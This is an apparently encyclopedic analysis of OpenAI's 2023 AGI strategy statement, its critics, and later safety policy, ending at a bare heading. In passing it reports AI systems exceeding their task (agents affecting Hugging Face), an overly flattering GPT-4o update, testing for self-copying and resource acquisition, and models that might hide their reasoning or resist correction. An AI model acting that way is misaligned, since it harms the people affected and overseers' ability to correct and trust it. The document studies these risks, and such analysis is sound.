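# "Planning for AGI and Beyond": OpenAI's 2023 strategy statement and its critics

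## What the statement said and where it came from

On 24 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a strategy statement, "Planning for AGI and beyond", on the company's website. He defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He argued that the world should arrive at AGI gradually, through repeated releases of increasingly powerful systems, that outsiders should audit the companies building it, and that everyone should share the benefits. OpenAI's unusual corporate structure, he argued, would keep the profit motive in check.

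OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encouraged its researchers to publish, and offered to share any patents with the world. How far the founders meant this openness to go is a little uncertain, because two versions of the announcement differ. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published by the Future of Life Institute, reproduces a press release that calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the copy on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". The programmer Simon Willison, who followed the mission statement through OpenAI's tax filings, found a plainer promise in the 2016 version: "we want to openly share our plans and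 capabilities along the way".

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first, and predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, so that it could take investors' money. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The journalist Sharon Goldman wrote in VentureBeat's *Am I the only one who found Open AI's latest blog post* (2023) that hundreds of millions of people had discovered OpenAI in the three months since, and that most of them surely knew little about its history with AGI. In February 2023 Microsoft, which had reportedly just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, launched a chatbot in its Bing search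 engine that was soon threatening users. Altman published his statement later that month.

### The text in order

Altman opened by arguing that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help people discover new science, but that it also carried "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Because the upside was so great, OpenAI did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". He then set out three principles. AGI should let humanity "maximally flourish in the universe". Its benefits, access to it and its governance should be shared widely and fairly. And OpenAI should get through the "massive risks" by releasing less powerful versions first and learning from them, to reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

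The short-term plan starts from that last principle. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company would release successively stronger models and learn from each before releasing the next. Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to see what is happening, adapt the economy, write regulation and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". He expected more use of AI to do good on the whole, but said OpenAI would grow more cautious as its systems neared AGI and would change course if the downsides of release came to outweigh the upsides.

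The statement next discusses alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. As an example of progress, Altman cited the move from the first GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which follow instructions. He wanted society to agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI and to leave individual users a lot of discretion within them. OpenAI would need new alignment techniques for stronger models. It planned to use AI first to help people evaluate the outputs of complex models, and later to help invent better alignment methods. The short-term plan ends with a hope for a "global conversation" about how to govern these systems and how to distribute their benefits and access to them.

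The next two paragraphs cover OpenAI's structure and outside checks. The structure included a Charter clause on assisting other projects, a cap on what shareholders could earn, and a nonprofit that could override for-profit interests. For outside checks, Altman favoured independent audits before release and, perhaps later, independent review before training begins and limits on how fast the leading developers increase their compute (the computing power used to train and run models). He also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one, and he wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size.

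The long-term section is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Altman wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". He warned that a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic, as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology. AI able to speed up science might also speed up its own development, so he expected the last stages of takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) to go quickly. He thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures". In a footnote, he added that many at OpenAI preferred short timelines (an early arrival of AGI) with a slow takeoff.

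### Which sentences bind

Much of the later dispute over the statement depends on how its sentences are worded. Some commit OpenAI to something, some commit it only if a condition is met, and some express a wish about the world.

| Strength | Wording | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential" | Treating the risks as smaller than that, though Altman gave no measure |
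| Firm | "we will talk about this in more detail later this year" (on audits) | Silence on audits to the end of 2023 |
| Firm, as a description | "We have a cap on the returns our shareholders can earn" | Nothing: true in February 2023, with no promise to keep the cap |
| Conditional | "At some point, it may be important to get independent review" (before training) | Nothing, until somebody decides that the point has come |
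| Conditional | "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" | Carrying on after the balance of harms has shifted, with OpenAI as judge of the balance |
| Hoped for | "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits" | Hard to say: it is an opinion about how developers should behave |
| Hoped for | "important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases" | A falling ratio, but there is no unit and no date |
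| Hoped for | "Our eventual hope is that the institutions of the world agree" (on bounds for AI) | Nothing OpenAI controls |

In the sentence about audits, Altman committed OpenAI only to talk about them. This sentence is the one most easily misread, because it sounds like a promise to be audited. "Efforts like ours" plainly includes OpenAI, and the company would look bad if it wrote that and then refused all audits. The statement uses its firmest verb for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future, but two people could agree that the sentence is binding and disagree entirely about what it requires on a given day.

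### Reviewers, drafts and footnotes

Altman thanked ten named people, along with the OpenAI team, for reviewing drafts. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Kevin Scott and Brad Smith were senior executives at Microsoft. Jack Clark had left OpenAI to help found a rival, Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe worked at another, DeepMind. Paul Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had once funded OpenAI. Brian Chesky ran Airbnb. The surprising reviewer was Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers had warned for years that AGI was likely to kill everyone.

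Soares later published his comments beside the draft and final wording, with some draft passages redacted at Altman's request. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (Soares, 2023) is the best record of how the text changed. In the draft, early releases would "avoid" a one-shot scenario. Soares doubted that they helped with the one-shot problems he expected, and the published verb is "minimize". An "amplifier of human will" became an "amplifier of humanity". The sentence on the ratio of safety progress to capability progress is new, and follows a comment that capabilities were running far ahead of alignment. The draft had OpenAI changing its "plans" if deployment turned harmful. Soares asked for something less vague, and the final text has "plans around continuous deployment", which is clearer but narrower, since the draft wording could have covered training as well as release.

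Nine other named reviewers and the OpenAI team also saw drafts, so readers cannot be sure which edits Soares prompted. Soares thought Altman had reworded sentences "so as to admit more models" without changing his position on the disagreements that mattered. The final version also added a definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", to the opening sentence, which is relevant to the critics discussed below.

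Altman was more candid in the footnotes than in the body. In one, he wrote that OpenAI had not foreseen how important scale would be, and that it changed its structure after realizing that "we simply wouldn't be able to raise enough money" as a nonprofit. He also conceded there that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", and that OpenAI had moved from expecting to release everything to looking for ways to share access and benefits safely. Both admissions are attached to the passage about the failure of expert predictions, so Altman was offering OpenAI's own reversals as evidence that one learns by doing. A less friendly reader can take them as evidence about how long OpenAI's principles last. Another footnote lists "gifts", ways in which things have gone better than people once feared. One is that AGI seems to need so much compute that the world will know who is building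 it.

### Critics who rejected the premise

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, criticized the statement on Twitter, and Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI* (2023) has the fullest account of her thread. She first objected that OpenAI's people "think they are positioned to decide what 'benefits all of humanity.'" She also pointed to a "rhetorical sleight of hand" in which the statement introduces AGI as a hypothetical, then describes it as something that has "potential". The reader is then considering how to manage something nobody has shown is coming. "Your system isn't AGI, it isn't a step towards AGI," she told the company. She said its products were already harming privacy, creative workers and the information people rely on, and were reproducing biases at scale.

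The grammatical point is right, and the shift happens between the second and third paragraphs of the statement. But Altman also wrote that progress "could hit a wall", and Futurism overstated his position by reporting that he called AGI unpreventable, when he said that society could not stop it *forever*.

Bender's later work strengthens the objection. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argued that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them, and that their vagueness helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting private and public money. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extended the charge to the term "AI", which covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots, and so suggests that a single technology can do all of these things. Together, these criticisms are about power more than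 vocabulary. A company that names the goal can also decide when it has reached it, and can set benefits promised to everyone later against harms to particular people now.

Altman's statement partly answers Bender's question of who will be the arbiter of values. He wanted shared governance and "public consultation for major decisions", and he wrote that humanity should determine its own future, so he did not claim to decide for it. But these are hopes, and he described no procedure by which the public could overrule OpenAI. Even TechTalks' *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (2023), a more sympathetic reading, raises the same question.

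In her VentureBeat piece, Goldman jokingly spliced Altman's sentences into the Book of Isaiah, but she also raised serious objections. She pointed out that there was no agreed definition of AGI, no agreement on whether it was near, no metric for its arrival, no clarity about what benefiting humanity would mean, and no general understanding of why anyone should want AGI if the risks were existential. Without those, she argued, readers could not tell a seer from a false prophet, and millions of people were hanging on Altman's words. She also quoted the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who likened the statement to a cult's manifesto, and admirers who found it reassuring.

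Daniel Bashir made the calmest version of the case two weeks after publication. *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (Bashir, 2023) argued that fundamental limitations separated the models behind ChatGPT from anything deserving the name AGI. Bashir also suggested dropping the term and "just saying what we mean". He wrote that overloaded words let people make statements that sound important but mean little. Two readers can both endorse planning for AGI while one imagines a system that learns new skills efficiently and the other imagines a machine that runs the economy, and these systems require different plans.

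Others were glad that the head of a leading laboratory had put existential risk in writing. Soares answered the draft's sentence about it with "hooray", though he doubted that OpenAI would act on it and thought the company was on course to get everyone killed. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), likened the statement to an oil company's pledge to behave once climate change becomes a real threat. He still concluded that "we should take the W", because OpenAI had volunteered things that look like commitments and outsiders could now try to hold it to them. His argument is a reason to prefer talk of risk to silence, though it doesn't answer Bender's view that such talk was part of the sales pitch.

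Altman later moved away from the term "AGI". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, reported that he now called it "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told her that dropping the term was a way to avoid regulation while building the same thing. Altman had earlier drawn suspicion for using it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, used the term twice without defining it.

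The charge of hype now looks weak as a claim about where the technology was going. During 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had resisted specialists for decades and found serious weaknesses in software, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ChatGPT's line of development led nowhere near general ability. Gebru and Bender replied in September 2026, in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (roughly, "Is superintelligence near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), that the hacking incidents were failures of security and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked. Their view of the mathematics seems wrong as a general account, though it may be right in single cases. They also argued that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from the company to its product. That argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are, and neither does Bender's demand that regulators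 attend to present harms to labour, education, healthcare and the environment, reported that November in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026).

The complaint about the word "AGI" has held up much better. Toner, who had reviewed Altman's draft, now thinks the term is close to useless. *The term AGI is almost useless* explains that the rival definitions once seemed likely to be met at about the same time, but AI's abilities have turned out to be too uneven for that. Some serious people say that AGI has already arrived, and others say it is a decade or more away. OpenAI has published two definitions, one about economically valuable work and one about being smarter than humans, and a system could meet either without meeting the other. Altman had tied OpenAI's growing caution to its systems getting "closer to AGI", but there is no agreed way to tell how close they are.

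## Gradual transition through repeated releases

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued for releasing models early because ideas that look sound on paper tend to work out differently in practice. A developer that wants to make a powerful system safe therefore has to learn from weaker ones that people already use. Governments, employers and ordinary users also have to learn from these weaker systems, and they can make their mistakes while a bad chatbot does limited damage. By the time a dangerous system exists, its developer and everyone else would already have handled one only slightly weaker. Altman expected this to reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations.

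The argument for gradual release depends on two assumptions that Altman didn't defend at length. Each system has to resemble the next closely enough for lessons to carry over, and the gaps between releases have to be long enough for people to learn those lessons. Most critics disputed one of these assumptions.

### Short timelines and spare chips

In a footnote, Altman preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff, so he wanted AGI to come soon even though he also wanted a slow, careful transition. He wrote that short timelines seemed to many at OpenAI "more amenable to coordination", which he didn't explain, and likely to leave less of a compute overhang.

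A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that already exists when a new method arrives, so whoever has the method can immediately use it on a large scale. Suppose somebody discovers how to build an AI system that does research as well as a person, and each running copy needs ten chips. If the world has 10,000 suitable chips, the discoverer can run at most 1,000 copies until factories make more chips. Even if the number of chips doubles every year, reaching 100,000 copies takes between six and seven years, during which people can study the first thousand. If 1,000,000 chips already exist when the method is discovered, there could be 100,000 copies in the first week.

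Chips get cheaper and more plentiful over time whatever AI researchers do, so on this reasoning it is better for the method to come early. The reasoning is weaker if the first thousand copies find a way to run on one chip each instead of ten, because their number could then rise tenfold without any new chips, and the early start would gain less time than it seemed to. The argument also doesn't support making more chips, since it favours finding the method while chips are scarce.

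In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if a shortage of compute keeps takeoff slow, making compute abundant would remove that constraint. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely didn't expect him to succeed, but estimated that even one percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. He later put OpenAI's 2025 compute deals at up to $1.5 trillion.

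Some of Lovely's readers replied that an overhang consists of idle chips, and that nobody is leaving these idle. Each new batch goes straight into training and running models, so developers can see what one increase in compute does before the next arrives. Many of the chips are also so specialized for today's kind of model that a very different method might not run well on them. This reply addresses the danger of a sudden rush into AI of capacity that nobody had been using for it, but not the case in the footnote. A data centre that serves chatbots can be switched to a new method, and then the total amount of compute matters, whether or not it was idle before. Lovely's charge mostly stands, because buying chips brings AGI sooner by removing the scarcity of compute that was supposed to make an early arrival safe.

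### What weak systems can teach

Soares rejected the assumption that lessons carry over. He expected a sharp change in what AI can do, regardless of how OpenAI timed its releases. In blunter notes added after publication, he wrote that handling one-shot situations takes much more than deploying weak systems, and that no leading developer was on track to acquire the rest. When a weak system misbehaves, its developer notices and retrains it. Successful repairs of this kind are poor evidence that a developer could fix a system strong enough to hide what it is doing or resist correction. Soares also suspected that the policy was "a rationalization" for carrying on with enjoyable work.

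Soares's second objection was to the balance of effort between safety and capability research. Altman had written that the two often have to advance together. Soares agreed that they were connected, but thought capability research was so far ahead that if it stopped in 2023, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do on existing models, such as working out what goes on inside them. He expected everyone to die if the ratio of safety to capability work stayed the same or improved only slightly.

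Altman brought some of the wording closer to Soares's views. He softened "avoid" to "minimize", added the sentence about the ratio, and dropped a clause about learning "as much as we can from our deployments". Soares had commented beside that clause that one can also learn by studying the insides of existing systems. Altman also cut a sentence on OpenAI's approach to alignment after Soares commented that the approach "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". But Altman kept the plan to have AI help invent alignment methods, and he did not change the sentence that states a preference for a gradual transition over a sudden one.

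### Lost time

Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten is mostly about the other assumption, that there is enough time between releases. He compares OpenAI's statement to a climate pledge from ExxonMobil. An environmentalist reading the pledge wonders whether climate change becomes a threat at any single moment, and whether an oil company would ever admit that the moment had come. Alexander grants that AI differs in one respect. Every half-degree of warming does harm, but some chatbots are harmless, so a company could sensibly build those now and worry later, although doing so uses up time.

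Alexander illustrated this with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. Its forecasters had expected superintelligence around 2043, which in 2023 would have left alignment researchers twenty years. After OpenAI's advances, they expected it in 2031, which left eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and nobody can say how much of the shift OpenAI caused. The 2031 forecast no longer looks like much of an overreaction. That July, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive "this decade".

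Alexander argued that a company that really wanted gradual adjustment would release one model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and then release the next. Instead, within three months of releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot, and it planned to announce GPT-4 soon after. OpenAI did delay GPT-4 for seven months for alignment testing, according to the newsletter *OpenAI paces the frontier* (2026). But that delay gave OpenAI time to study the model before release, while Alexander wanted everyone else to have time to get used to a model after its release.

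He then tried to construct the arguments that OpenAI might have had in mind, and they are better than anything in the statement:

- **The race argument.** Suppose a careful developer is two years ahead of careless ones. It can spend that lead only once, by slowing down. Two extra years with a nearly dangerous system would teach alignment researchers more than two extra years of stopping chatbots from using bad words, so the developer should run at full speed now and slow down later.
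- **The compute argument.** If researchers find the efficient algorithms now, later progress will depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they leave easy improvements undiscovered, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find them itself and improve very quickly.
- **The fire-alarm argument.** A frightening but survivable accident might finally produce an international response. It would be better to have it five years before the truly dangerous systems than five months before.

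Alexander was sceptical of all of them. Leads hadn't lasted. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and other companies had language and image models comparable to OpenAI's within months of their release. The alignment researchers he talked to said existing systems already gave them enough to work on. And the plan works only if companies that have raced for years become careful just when racing is most profitable.

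Events after ChatGPT's release support him on the first point. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called the release a "starting gun" for interest and spending, and observed that this effect has little to do with whether progress is smooth or sudden. The effect also weakens the footnote's claim about coordination, since more money and more competitors make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. Altman had listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day make OpenAI rethink deployment. By his own standard, the race counts against the release policy, although rivals were already building similar models and some of the race would have happened anyway.

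### A fifth of the compute

Comparing the computing power given to safety and capability work is a rough way to check the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years by building an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then running it on a vast scale. OpenAI admitted that its existing techniques relied on people supervising AI and "will not scale to superintelligence". It promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem, spread over four years.

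The team never got close to 20 percent. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen sources that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including the spare capacity that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute grew tenfold, a fifth of the old total would be 2 percent of the new one.

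Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had expected other teams to contribute to the work, so it could still have delivered the compute to them later. But when chips were short, its leaders evidently didn't treat the sentence about the ratio as a constraint. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn noted that this put much more weight on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make future ones safe.

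### The March 2025 restatement

OpenAI made this preference a general position in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to see AGI as a sudden moment, and thought the only way to practise for it was to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave the example of GPT-2, a language model it at first declined to release in full in 2019. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

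Altman had already placed the first AGI on a continuum in 2023, but the account of GPT-2 was new. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in that release, said it was wrong. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that OpenAI released the model incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step", and that none of its caution came from thinking AGI would be sudden. On his account, the caution over GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment. Brundage worried about the purpose of the revised history, which seemed to him to set up a burden of proof under which people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and otherwise the company should "just keep shipping".

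The order of events supports Brundage, since OpenAI released a partial version first and the full model months later. Mowshowitz agreed with him. Critics in 2019 had wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, which it couldn't have undone. Mowshowitz argued that waiting let the company test whether the model was dangerous while it could still turn the model off, and that the fear looks silly only in hindsight. OpenAI nevertheless repeated its own account in its April 2026 principles.

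The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares heads, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's opinion and not the institute's. The response points out that a continuous trend need not be slow. OpenAI had predicted, on the same page, that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years. Such an upheaval could be predictable without being manageable. The response also objects that OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to continue, and argues that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. It adds that OpenAI presented its research on AI-written critiques, published in 2022, as a safety method that improves with more capable models, without mentioning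 its own warning a year later that existing techniques would not scale. OpenAI did concede that using intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven".

Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so gradually. Mowshowitz thought that several releases had already been larger jumps, and counted GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible examples. He expected the most important jumps to come when safety methods stop working. He still supported releasing models for the time being, provided developers "use it in part to figure out when to stop".

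OpenAI partly met that condition. It wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users or restricted settings, or release things the AI had made but not the AI itself. This is more specific than the 2023 promise to "significantly change our plans", but it doesn't define the level of risk at which OpenAI would take any of these steps.

### Learning from use in 2026

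OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of an unreleased model inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, improved its tests and safeguards, and then restored access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience supports that conclusion in part, since OpenAI learned something from use that it hadn't learned from advance testing. But OpenAI could monitor and halt this use, so the experience is a much weaker argument for releasing each new model to the public.

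Altman's original argument treated release as the step that needed pacing, but gradual releases do not address harm that a model can do before its release. In August 2026, after an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their task and affected the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* drew attention to the risks of developing and testing models internally.

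OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. He said that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment had been closely tied to general progress in AI, as Altman had said in 2023. He also warned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence, which was close to the worry Soares had raised three and a half years earlier. OpenAI's main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, was becoming less dependable.

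The purpose of gradual release was to give people time to prepare, but Pachocki wrote in his essay that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. If development stayed on its path, he expected the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development. Trager thought gradual release needed smaller steps than these.

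Alexander's fire-alarm argument has done better than he expected. The incidents were alarming but not catastrophic, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Pachocki urged governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority. Nobody knows whether the warning came five years early or five months early. Pachocki judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

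## Audits, review before training and slowing down

On 22 March 2023, less than a month after Altman published the statement, the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It quoted his remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of compute. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, responded, "We agree. That point is now." They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

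Altman replied at an MIT event that April. He agreed that caution was needed, but said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. In May he gave the US Senate a more useful answer, proposing compulsory independent audits and a federal agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke licences. Congress did not create the agency, so OpenAI went on deciding for itself whether it was time to slow down or seek outside review before training.

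The signatories and Altman could disagree so easily because OpenAI's 2023 statement left most of the working parts of its proposals blank:

| Proposal | Trigger in the text | Who was to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Before each new release | Not stated |
| Independent review of training | "At some point" | Not stated |
| Limits on the growth of compute | The same "point" | "the most advanced efforts", by agreement |
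| Public standards for stopping a run, or releasing or withdrawing a model | None | Not stated |
| Government insight into training | Runs "above a certain scale" | Not stated |
| Coordinated slowing | "critical junctures" | The developers together |

No American law required any of these things in February 2023.

### Audits before release

OpenAI had already let outsiders test GPT-4. Its system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, describes work by more than 50 outside experts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, checked whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. This testing fell short of an audit because OpenAI chose the testers, decided what they could use, and kept the decision about release. An auditor checks a company against a standard that the company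 didn't set, and also reports to someone outside the company.

In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the policy. OpenAI would test a model at least every time its effective compute doubled (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power). A model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor would therefore need at least three rounds of tests along the way. OpenAI would score each model with and without its safeguards. If it still scored "high" with them, OpenAI would not release it, and if it scored "critical", OpenAI would not develop it further. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked having one threshold for release and another for further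 training. The forum post also praised the policy, but its author later withdrew most of the praise after deciding that the thresholds were too high and that a quite dangerous model could still pass.

The 2023 framework also provided for qualified third parties to audit the scores as often as OpenAI's own safety advisory group specified. With this provision and the Senate testimony, Altman kept his narrow promise to say more about audits that year.

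OpenAI weakened the provision for outsiders when it revised the policy in April 2025. It would now bring in third-party evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if this was feasible. Decisions remained inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the result. That committee can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), which makes it a meaningful check on Altman, but its members sit on OpenAI's own board.

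The most disputed change in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is partly reasonable, because a safeguard that only one company applies does little good once the same danger is available elsewhere. But it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. In 2023 Altman had listed an unsafe race as a reason to rethink releases, but under the 2025 policy a rival's unsafe release could be a reason to relax the rules for them.

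Meanwhile, OpenAI's safety testing got shorter. After the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, a spokesperson told the Washington Post that it "didn't cut corners", while another representative admitted that it had compressed the safety review to a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, answered that automation had let the company strike "a good balance", as The Decoder reported. Automation answers part of the complaint, since a computer can run a fixed set of tests overnight, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

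By August 2026 OpenAI was promising more outside testing. It could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model. In September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment. He also endorsed two California bills on who may assess or audit AI systems and how independent they must be. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now backed, and wrote that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

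AB 1405, one of the bills Lehane endorsed, would make AI auditors register and meet requirements for independence, transparency and accountability. Such rules matter because a company that hires its own auditor has reason to pick a lenient one. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law specifies what those auditors must check and to whom they must report. The value of an AI auditor's opinion will depend on similar rules.

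### Before a training run

The argument for Altman's second proposal, independent review before training, was that an audit before release comes too late for a model that can do harm during training. OpenAI came closest to this proposal on 28 September 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organized argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI was extending the idea from deployment to training.

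The wording is firmer than in 2023, when OpenAI wrote that review "may be important". It is also narrower, because a developer can start a training run and write the documentation before continuing it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Nuclear safety cases also differ in that the operator writes them but a regulator can reject them. If OpenAI both writes and accepts its own safety case, that is careful internal review. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described checks for moving a model from research to staff use and then to release. These are also internal review unless outsiders can block the model at each step.

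Agreed limits on the growth of compute have made the least progress, and OpenAI has bought as much compute as it could since 2023. Efforts to give governments insight into large training runs have made more progress, though not steadily. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union had already imposed legal duties on developers in 2024, and California did so in September 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets these duties.

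California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. Unlike Altman's statement, both laws set penalties, of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue in the EU. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. Governments therefore learn more about finished models than about the plan for the next one.

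Public standards for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model are still mostly published company policies. In April 2025, OpenAI chose on its own to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering.

### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the autumn pause

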